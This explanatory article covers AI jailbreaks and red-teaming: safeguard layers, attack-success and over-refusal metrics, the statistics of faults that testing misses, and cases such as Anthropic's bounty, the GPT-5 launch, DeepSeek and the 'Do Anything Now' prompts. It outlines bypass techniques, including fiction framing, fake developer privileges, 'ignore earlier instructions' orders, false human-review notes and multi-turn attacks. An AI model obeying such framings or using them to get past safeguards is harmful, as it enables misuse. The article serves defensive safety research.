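# Why jailbreaks return after red-teaming, and how safety fixes can create new weaknesses

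## What jailbreaks, safeguards and red-teaming are

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to keep them from helping with certain things, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. They do this with safeguards. A safeguard is any layer that prevents misuse, such as training that teaches the model to decline, a separate program that watches the conversation, or limits on who may use the model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help the safeguards are meant to block. In red-teaming, people or programs try to break the safeguards so that the developer can fix the faults.

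Jailbreaks often return in a slightly different form after a fix. For example, testers may discover before release that a model which declines a dangerous request will answer it as dialogue in a short story. The developer trains the model on examples of the trick, confirms that the testers' prompt now fails, and releases the model. Some weeks later, users get the same help by asking for a stage play, because the fix stopped the reported prompt but left the underlying fault in place. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went through many such rounds with users over the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told the model to play a character without rules.

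### What counts as a jailbreak

Developers define "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a draft scale of jailbreak severity in July 2026 that covers any unusual prompting that gets past any of a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses the word in its jailbreak tests only for prompts that get past the model's own refusal training. OpenAI ran those tests without the classifiers that protect the product, so a prompt can count as a jailbreak in its results and still fail for a real user. The broader meaning is more useful to someone who has to fix jailbreaks, because a user who obtains a forbidden answer has got past every layer of safeguards.

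Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to redesign it for each one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only help that the developer was withholding as a precaution.

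Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious misuse takes persistence. In 2025, Anthropic expected that an attacker seeking help with weapons of mass destruction would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If a jailbreak worked for only one question, that attacker would have to find another for the next step. Narrow jailbreaks can still be serious, because under Anthropic's draft scale a single output can raise the severity rating by itself, for example by revealing a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. Narrow jailbreaks also tend to survive testing. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, red-teamers had by January 2026 spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones.

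### What people mean by red-teaming

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term and distinguished red-teaming from penetration testing. Red-teamers model an adversary and map where a system is vulnerable to that adversary, while penetration testers probe the system directly for vulnerabilities. Much of what AI companies call red-teaming looks more like penetration testing.

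In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey presented at the AIES conference on AI ethics in 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreed definition of red-teaming. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition doesn't specify who does the testing, how long it lasts, which dangers it covers, or what happens to the results.

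Organisations differed on all of these. Some ran a single round, while others used early rounds to decide where to look next. Some hired subject experts, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Others recruited crowds who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some used language models to attack other language models. These choices affected what testers found. In one exercise, testers working against the clock kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

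In all six of the survey's cases, red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic evaluations seemed to have missed, which is a good argument for doing it. But developers often withheld the details of what they changed afterwards, and Feffer and colleagues frequently could not tell whether the changes had dealt with the problem. A developer's statement that it red-teamed a model is therefore evidence of effort, but weak evidence that the testing was thorough and even weaker evidence that the problems were fixed.

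### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Testers usually measure a safeguard's strength by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that obtain the forbidden help. Anthropic reported that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%.

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide the measurement into four parts: a set of harmful requests, the conditions under which the attacker works, a judge (a person or a program) who decides whether each answer counts as a success, and a rule for adding up the results. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and the judge measures it accurately.

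The way a test combines repeated attempts can affect an attack's reported success rate more than anything else. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent. Its success rate is 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI now reports one of its tests this way, counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

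The choice of prompts also affects the results. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biological requests, they refused 98.2% and 10.3% respectively. These are large improvements, but attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges this. It drew half the prompts from an attacker program that had played no part in training Astra. This is a sensible way to check that Astra hasn't merely learned to refuse the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

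A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a second measure is needed: over-refusal, or how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many ordinary requests. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38% and was similarly robust on synthetic tests. The trade-off remains, however. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also let through fewer harmless biology requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, which made a harmless request nearly five times as likely to be refused.

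### The layers a request meets

A request to a current system passes several safeguards, and a jailbreak has to get past all those that apply to it.

**Account and access checks** come first. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive biological and cybersecurity help for vetted users, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers, so a jailbreak report needs to record the type of account used.

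**Classifiers** are separate automated systems that judge requests or answers and can block them. For Astra, a fast classifier checks only whether a message involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It sends flagged messages to a slower model, which identifies the type of potential harm and blocks high-risk answers. Classifiers can also redirect requests instead of simply refusing them. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model.

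**The model's own refusals** come from refusal training. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline, then reward it for answers that people or other AI systems judge acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of AI developers, points out that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact. A jailbreak therefore only has to get the model to use dangerous knowledge it still has.

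**Output classifiers** check the answer before the user sees it. In the simplest arrangement, used by OpenAI's image generator, one check covers the text and pictures that go in and another covers the finished image. Text can be checked while the model is still writing it. Some of Astra's classifiers do this by reading patterns in the model's internal calculations. If the patterns look dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a second check has judged it.

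**Later monitoring** looks for patterns across conversations that no single exchange reveals, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking steps. Accounts that cross a threshold get an automated review and sometimes a human one, and the developer may restrict or ban them. This layer often acts after the user already has an answer, but it is still useful against anyone who needs dozens more answers.

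Developers stack layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, about one attack in a hundred gets through both. If the same disguise fools both, the second layer adds almost nothing. To make shared failures less likely, OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers.

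The layers also differ in how fast a developer can change them, which often determines what kind of fix a newly found jailbreak gets. Within hours, an engineer can restrict an account, lower the score at which a classifier blocks, or rewrite the instructions of a prompted classifier, which is an ordinary language model told to judge text. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, need retraining, but the Frontier Model Forum describes that as relatively quick. A larger purpose-built classifier takes longer. In June 2026, Anthropic took just under three weeks to produce one against a single reported technique. Refusal training is usually the slowest layer to change, because the developer has to retrain the model and then check that this hasn't damaged its other behaviour. OpenAI partly avoids this delay by training Astra's stricter boundary in advance, so that it can switch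 the boundary on when needed.

Lowering a classifier's threshold is a quick fix, but it blocks more harmless requests along with harmful ones. A fix to a classifier that reads a model's internal calculations also does not automatically carry over to the next model, because OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers again for each one.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Safety teams have borrowed much of their vocabulary from software security, including vulnerabilities, bug bounties and regression tests, but the comparison has limits. An engineer can usually reproduce a conventional software flaw, trace it to particular lines of code, correct them, and write a test that will fail if the flaw returns. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes two OpenAI cases that show the contrast. US government testers took control of ChatGPT Agent sessions by combining conventional security flaws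 with a hijacking of the AI agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. When British government testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards, OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training.

One reason is that a chatbot has to accept any text in any language, while a program that expects a date can reject everything else. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when someone rephrases it, breaks it into steps or puts it in another context. Blocking the reported wording stops only that version, and nobody can list all the others.

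Another is that even if a developer has a detailed written policy, the model does not execute it. The model has learned from examples a tendency to decline some requests and answer others, and it generalises from those examples to new requests, sometimes oddly. Government testers found that adding a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past some of Anthropic's early classifiers. Presumably no engineer had decided that the classifiers should accept such notes.

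A jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a single faulty line of code, because the behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values. Those values also produce the model's good answers, so more training against one jailbreak can leave the model refusing ordinary medical questions. Fixes are also hard to confirm because a model's output is partly random. A reported prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is weak evidence that it has been fixed.

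Ordinary software also has families of related flaws, and a hasty fix for one reported flaw can miss the others. The remedy is similar for jailbreaks. When government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking the one exploit. The end point, however, has no close parallel in ordinary software. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any system built on deep learning. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks hard to find, so on this view a "fixed" jailbreak is one that has become rare and hard to reproduce.

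### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of red-teaming tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One problem is that known jailbreaks return. They can return as variants, which are reworded or altered to exploit the same fault. They can also be rediscovered by someone who didn't learn of the fault from an earlier finder, or return through regression, when a later change to the model or its safeguards undoes a fix. One of these can happen without the others. When OpenAI reran its collection of past jailbreaks on Astra, it found no material regressions, but its search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with writing software exploits.

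A safety fix creates a new weakness when it gives attackers an opening that did not exist before. Saying that fixes can do this is a stronger claim than saying they have drawbacks such as over-refusal, which developers document freely. To show that a fix created a weakness, someone has to attack the system both with the fix and without it.

Testing would have to continue after release even if every fix worked perfectly, because attackers invent methods that no tester tried and developers keep changing the models and their safeguards. Rerunning old prompts will catch a regression, but testers also have to keep looking for new methods.

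## Estimating what a test before release has missed

Testers make thousands of attempts to jailbreak a model before release, and users then make millions. A fault too rare for the testers to find can therefore appear on the first day of public use, even if the testers were skilled and the model has not changed. Basic probability shows how much testing can miss, and how much a developer has learned when it reports that "no universal jailbreak was found".

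### The chance of missing a rare fault

The formula for an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts also gives the testers' chance of finding a fault. If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of exposing the fault, the testers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, testers who make 5,000 attempts have about a 61% chance of missing it. If users then make a million similar attempts, they will almost certainly find it, and will hit it 100 times on average. The testers would have needed about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it before release. The table gives the chance of finding faults of different rarity at least once.

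| Independent attempts | Fault appears 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A test of ordinary size is good at finding common faults but nearly useless for finding one-in-a-million faults, some of which may be serious.

### What a clean result rules out

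A test in which no attack succeeds limits how common a fault can be. The usual upper limit is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of all failing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 independent attempts without a success, the true rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, and at that rate a million similar attempts by users would succeed about 1,000 times. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero.

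The limit depends heavily on what counts as an independent attempt. For the 198,000 attempts that found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's defences, the rule gives a limit of about 1 in 66,000. But the red-teamers made roughly two attempts a minute, so many were presumably small changes to a prompt that had just failed. A developer learns little more from a hundred rewordings of one bad idea than from the first. Counting testers or distinct techniques instead of prompts gives a much smaller *n*, and so a weaker but more believable limit.

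Real attackers also adapt. They drop what fails and develop what partly works, so their chance of success rises over time, but the formula is valid only if that chance stays constant. They also share what they find. One person may need 10,000 attempts to discover a jailbreak, but anyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time, so the original rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't apply to them.

The rule of three applies only to attempts like those in the test. If testers wrote short English prompts in a plain chat window and found no failures, their result sets no upper bound on the failure rate in long conversations, in other languages, or in a product whose developer has added its own instructions and tools. Making more attempts of the same kind doesn't help. Testers have to test under the conditions users will have, and test again when those conditions change.

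### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

When testers do find faults, the overlap between separate teams gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose that one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's faults. If it has also found a quarter of all the faults there are, then its 15 are a quarter of the total, and the total is 60:

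20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams found 30 different faults (20 + 15 − 5), so an estimated 30 have yet to be found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

This estimate is usually too low for jailbreaks, because some faults are easy for everyone to find. For example, a model might have 10 easy faults, each of which any team has an 80% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, a team finds 8 easy faults and 10 hard ones. Two such teams will have about 7 faults in common, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives a total of about 47, when the true total is 210. The large overlap shows that the teams have found nearly all the easy faults, but it is almost no evidence of how many hard ones remain.

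The estimate falls further when teams share information. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one campaign in which 19 testers with doctoral training in biology looked for jailbreaks over ten days and discussed their work in a shared chat channel. Those discussions probably helped them find more, but they also mean that any overlap between the testers' findings can't be used to estimate what they missed. If teams instead divide the search between them, the estimate will be too high, because they will rarely find the same fault.

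Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault. In another GPT-5 campaign, testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreak reports, which fell into six distinct groups. An overlap estimate based on 277 faults would differ greatly from one based on six. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. In the example above, finding 4 shared faults instead of 5 would raise the estimated total from 60 to 75.

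The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two independent teams of similar skill find many faults but almost none in common, there are probably many more to find. Even if most of their faults overlap, the developer can't assume that they have found nearly all of them. Developers could collect this evidence more often than they do, since they already use several outside groups. For example, the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the bug-bounty company HackerOne helped Anthropic attack Constitutional Classifiers++, the 2026 successor to its original classifiers. But the overlap between such groups would mean little unless they attacked the same version without sharing notes.

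### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Counting only successes hides the difference between a prompt that would work once in a hundred tries and one that would work once in a billion, since both may fail on the first try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict faults that a test is too small to show directly. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer contains the forbidden behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

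Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in a thousand has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, one prompt in 10,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. A developer could make this forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts in which the model never gave a harmful answer.

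To check the method, the team had a version of Claude without refusal training write large numbers of prompts asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample and compared the forecast with the result for a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones.

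A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate could be 1 in 100, and that difference may decide whether a model is released. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because repeatedly sampling whole answers took a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

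More importantly, Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts after release would come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers would not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. Their method therefore accounts for the greater number of prompts after release, but not for changes in the kinds of prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the underlying probabilities with less computation. They first gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

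Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is impractical, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If a harmful answer was a thousand times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counted as a thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

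They also asked another model to reword each request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Even an accurate test of the original wording would have been useless for predicting what users would see, so a test sample has to include the variety of wordings they will use. When the team estimated the probabilities for 30% of the reworded requests, they could predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly well.

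Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights (its learned values), which developers have for their own models but most outside testers don't. They tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate elicitation probabilities, which could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. OpenAI now simulates deployment by running models on prompts that resemble real use. This helps with changed conditions, but such simulations lose precision once a behaviour is rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out.

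### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Two exercises that Anthropic ran on its Constitutional Classifiers show that a test that finds no universal jailbreak does not rule one out. In a two-month bug bounty, outside testers tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of the model for a week, and a team of two found one.

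| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 hours |
| Task | ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top prize announced | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Best result | no more than six questions answered in full detail | four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and one with a borderline case |

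The rule of three shows that the bounty's result is compatible with the demonstration's. If each of the 183 bounty testers counts as one independent trial, their lack of success is still consistent with a success rate as high as about one in 61. At that rate, the 339 people in the demonstration would produce five or six universal jailbreaks. If we count hours instead of testers, the rate could be as high as about one per 1,600 hours, which would produce two or three in the demonstration.

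The demonstration was also easier in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. The bounty tested the early prototype with the high rate of over-refusal, so the systems may have differed too.

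The timing suggests that participants were learning. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If successes came at a constant rate, the chance that all four would fall in the last two days of seven is (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Late successes aren't surprising, because participants had to work through the questions in order and the prizes were announced only on the third day. But a developer that had stopped the test after five days would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions.

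The bounty's result also depends on what counted as a failure. Anthropic compared the detail in each answer with what an unprotected model would give. No report answered all ten questions with even half that detail, and nobody answered more than six with similar detail. Testers therefore did extract some harmful information. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected at the time that a jailbreak covering only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps.

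One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so it didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but it makes no difference to an attacker who gets the answer which part of the system let it through.

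### The launch of GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming it. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* says that at least three groups of researchers reported breaking the model within a day of its release. Two security companies got it to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail, NeuralTrust with three messages and Tenable with four. The outside researchers and the pre-release testers had different targets, so these results don't show that a few hours of outside effort beat 5,000 hours of testing.

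GPT-5 was a group of models. OpenAI directed its outside testing at gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, while NeuralTrust attacked gpt-5-chat, according to its statement in SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. The models can differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. When OpenAI attached known jailbreaks to requests about nonviolent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the faster gpt-5-main.

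The launch-day attackers and OpenAI's testers also looked for different harms. The testers concentrated on whether the model would help plan violent attacks, biological weapons, reliable jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. OpenAI had built its strongest protection, a pair of automated monitors, for biology. A recipe for a Molotov cocktail would not trigger them, so the launch-day attackers mainly had to get past the model's own training. The jailbreaks they found were real but narrow, and the stakes were fairly low.

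Testers did find weaknesses during the 5,000 hours. The 19 biology testers reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or about one every eight hours. Three of the 46 contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a biological weapon, though it concluded that its monitor would have blocked all three. Gray Swan's testers succeeded in 0.98% of 28,367 attempts, again mostly against the model rather than the full set of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card. OpenAI also acknowledged that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release.

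Microsoft's red team found that gpt-5-thinking was highly resistant to generic jailbreaks in a single message, but that tailored attacks over several messages sometimes worked. NeuralTrust and Tenable both later used attacks over several messages. Testing had found this weakness, not missed it, but the weakness remained.

The third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 out of 100 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The score rose to 57 with basic instructions and to 55 with stricter ones. The older GPT-4o scored 29, 81 and 97 in the same three conditions. These scores combine security and safety with "business alignment", so they don't measure jailbreaks alone, and SPLX sells the kind of protection it recommends. But the differences between conditions show why a test result for one configuration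 is a poor guide to another.

Readers of a system card therefore learn less from the total number of testing hours than from how many were spent attacking the exact model, safeguards and type of harm in question. Five thousand hours shared among 400 people is about twelve hours each, spread over several subjects.

### Human and automated attackers

The type of attacker also determines what a test can find. In 2024, developers of new defences mostly tested them with automated attacks that sent a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers at the data company Scale AI attack four such defences. The testers had to obtain 240 kinds of harmful answer through ordinary conversations. Each person had at most 30 minutes for each kind and no information from colleagues, and a second person tried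 if the first was only partly successful. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the results.

For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three defences whose code was public, and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. The humans' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. The fourth defence, Cygnet, had withstood every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but the humans broke it for 70.4% of the behaviours. Successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, and 92% of them needed more than one message.

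A developer choosing between the defences Cygnet and RR on automated scores would also have picked the one that was weaker against people. Cygnet looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but the human testers had more success against Cygnet.

Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated results. The humans could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had one message each, though two of them could use the model's internal workings, which the humans couldn't see. Human testing also cost far more. The study is better evidence of how much testing conditions matter, since a score of 0% against single messages gave developers almost no information about how a model would handle conversations.

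Automated attackers have since improved greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The attacker tries a prompt, studies the response and tries again. OpenAI rewarded it for successful attacks and rewarded the defending models for resisting, so both improved together. In a copy of an existing prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. The contest tested hidden instructions, not attempts to persuade a model to explain how to make a weapon, so it doesn't show that automated attackers are now better at every kind of jailbreak. But the 2024 result no longer supports a general claim that humans find more than automated attackers.

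An adaptive attacker like GPT-Red can make far more attempts than a human team, which helps it find rare faults. It can also find common ones. An early version discovered a new type of attack, in which the attacker imitates the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI found that it worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. By the formula, two or three attempts of this type should have been enough to find the fault. Earlier testers presumably missed it because none had tried this type of attack, and another million attempts of the familiar types would probably have missed it too.

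## How known jailbreaks return after release

Some jailbreaks that users report after a release were already known. A tester may have reported the same trick months earlier, or people may have been using it on a competitor's model. The developer has to work out how it came back, because restoring a fix that an update removed is a different job from broadening a fix that was too narrow.

### Five routes and their signs

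A known jailbreak can return by five routes. In the table, the "original prompt" is the one in the earliest report.

| Route | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The developer never fixed the finding | The original prompt still works, and it worked on every version in between |
| The fix covered only the reported wording | The original prompt fails, but a reworded one gets the same help |
| A later model or update brought the fault back (regression) | The original prompt works now but failed on a version released after the fix |
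| Someone found the fault independently (rediscovery) | The new prompt exploits the same fault, shares no distinctive wording with earlier ones, and comes from someone who had not seen them |
| Someone copied the jailbreak from another model or a public collection | The prompt, or long stretches of it, appeared earlier in a public post or in an attack on another model |

A model may be vulnerable to a known jailbreak because the developer never fixed it, fixed it too narrowly, or made a later change that undid the fix. The attacker may have rediscovered the jailbreak or copied it from someone else. Explaining an incident often means establishing both why the model was vulnerable and how the attacker learned of the fault. For example, someone may copy an old prompt from a forum and find that it works because the developer never dealt with it.

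To diagnose a returning jailbreak, the developer first runs the original prompt on the current model many times. If the prompt used to work once in ten tries, an unchanged model will still resist ten tries in a row about 35% of the time. That chance falls below 5% after about 30 tries. If the prompt does work, the developer runs it on saved earlier versions. If one of them resists it, that suggests a regression. If it works on all of them, no fix ever worked.

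If only the new prompt works, the developer tries it on the version from before the fix. If it works there, the weakness existed before the fix, and someone then has to judge whether both prompts rely on the same trick.

Tracing where the attacker got the prompt takes different evidence. Long stretches of matching text are strong evidence of copying, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence of rediscovery, because people can read about a technique and write it up in their own words. Outside researchers can rarely complete the diagnosis because they don't see a developer's record of fixes and often can't access old versions of the model.

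### Findings that developers left unfixed

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it already knew of jailbreaks that worked on it. It had asked workers to try to get around the model's rules and had trained the model on the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says this training "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks and includes examples that worked on the launch version, one of which abused the system prompt. OpenAI planned to address the remaining jailbreaks with usage policies, monitoring and later updates. A user who reported one of these jailbreaks after launch would therefore have been reporting a problem that testing had already found.

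By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But jailbreak prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 mostly still worked on GPT-4. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports that they succeeded 87.2% of the time on average. The rate was only 45.2% for harmful content, the category where GPT-4's restrictions were strictest.

OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2025, when it published GPT-5's system card with the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak still unfixed.

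A jailbreak can also go unfixed because nobody acts on the report. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of the Grok models, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated reply. xAI may still have fixed the flaw without telling him.

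*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) provides the clearest recent case. It reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every dangerous request that the researchers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two further attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

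The old prompt worked on both models, which suggests that DeepSeek never fixed the fault. DeepSeek could have fixed it after V3.2 and lost the fix before V4-Pro, but the tests give no evidence of that. A developer who tested only direct requests might miss the fault, because the score on those was perfect.

DeepSeek can't recall the copies of V4-Pro that people have downloaded, so no later fix will reach them. It could still add classifiers to its own online service, where Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks.

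### How users revised "Do Anything Now"

Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, and the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts became the best known. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest record of how such prompts changed. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, usually because the people sharing them had labelled them that way. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

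Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts continued sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To trace how prompts evolved, Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair and grouped similar prompts into 131 families, which they called "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, and 24 accounts spread them across seven sources. The researchers suggest that people shared and altered the prompts that worked and dropped the rest.

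The original DAN family first appeared in the data on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. In a typical prompt, the user told ChatGPT to play a character that would lose points whenever it refused.

In February a new family appeared, with prompts more than twice as long on average. The new prompts added claims of special developer privileges, orders to ignore earlier instructions, and demands that the model make up an answer if it didn't have one. Other families used a fictional world, two characters who contradicted each other, or a claim that the conversation was an exception to the usual rules. Users stopped sharing the original family after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking it.

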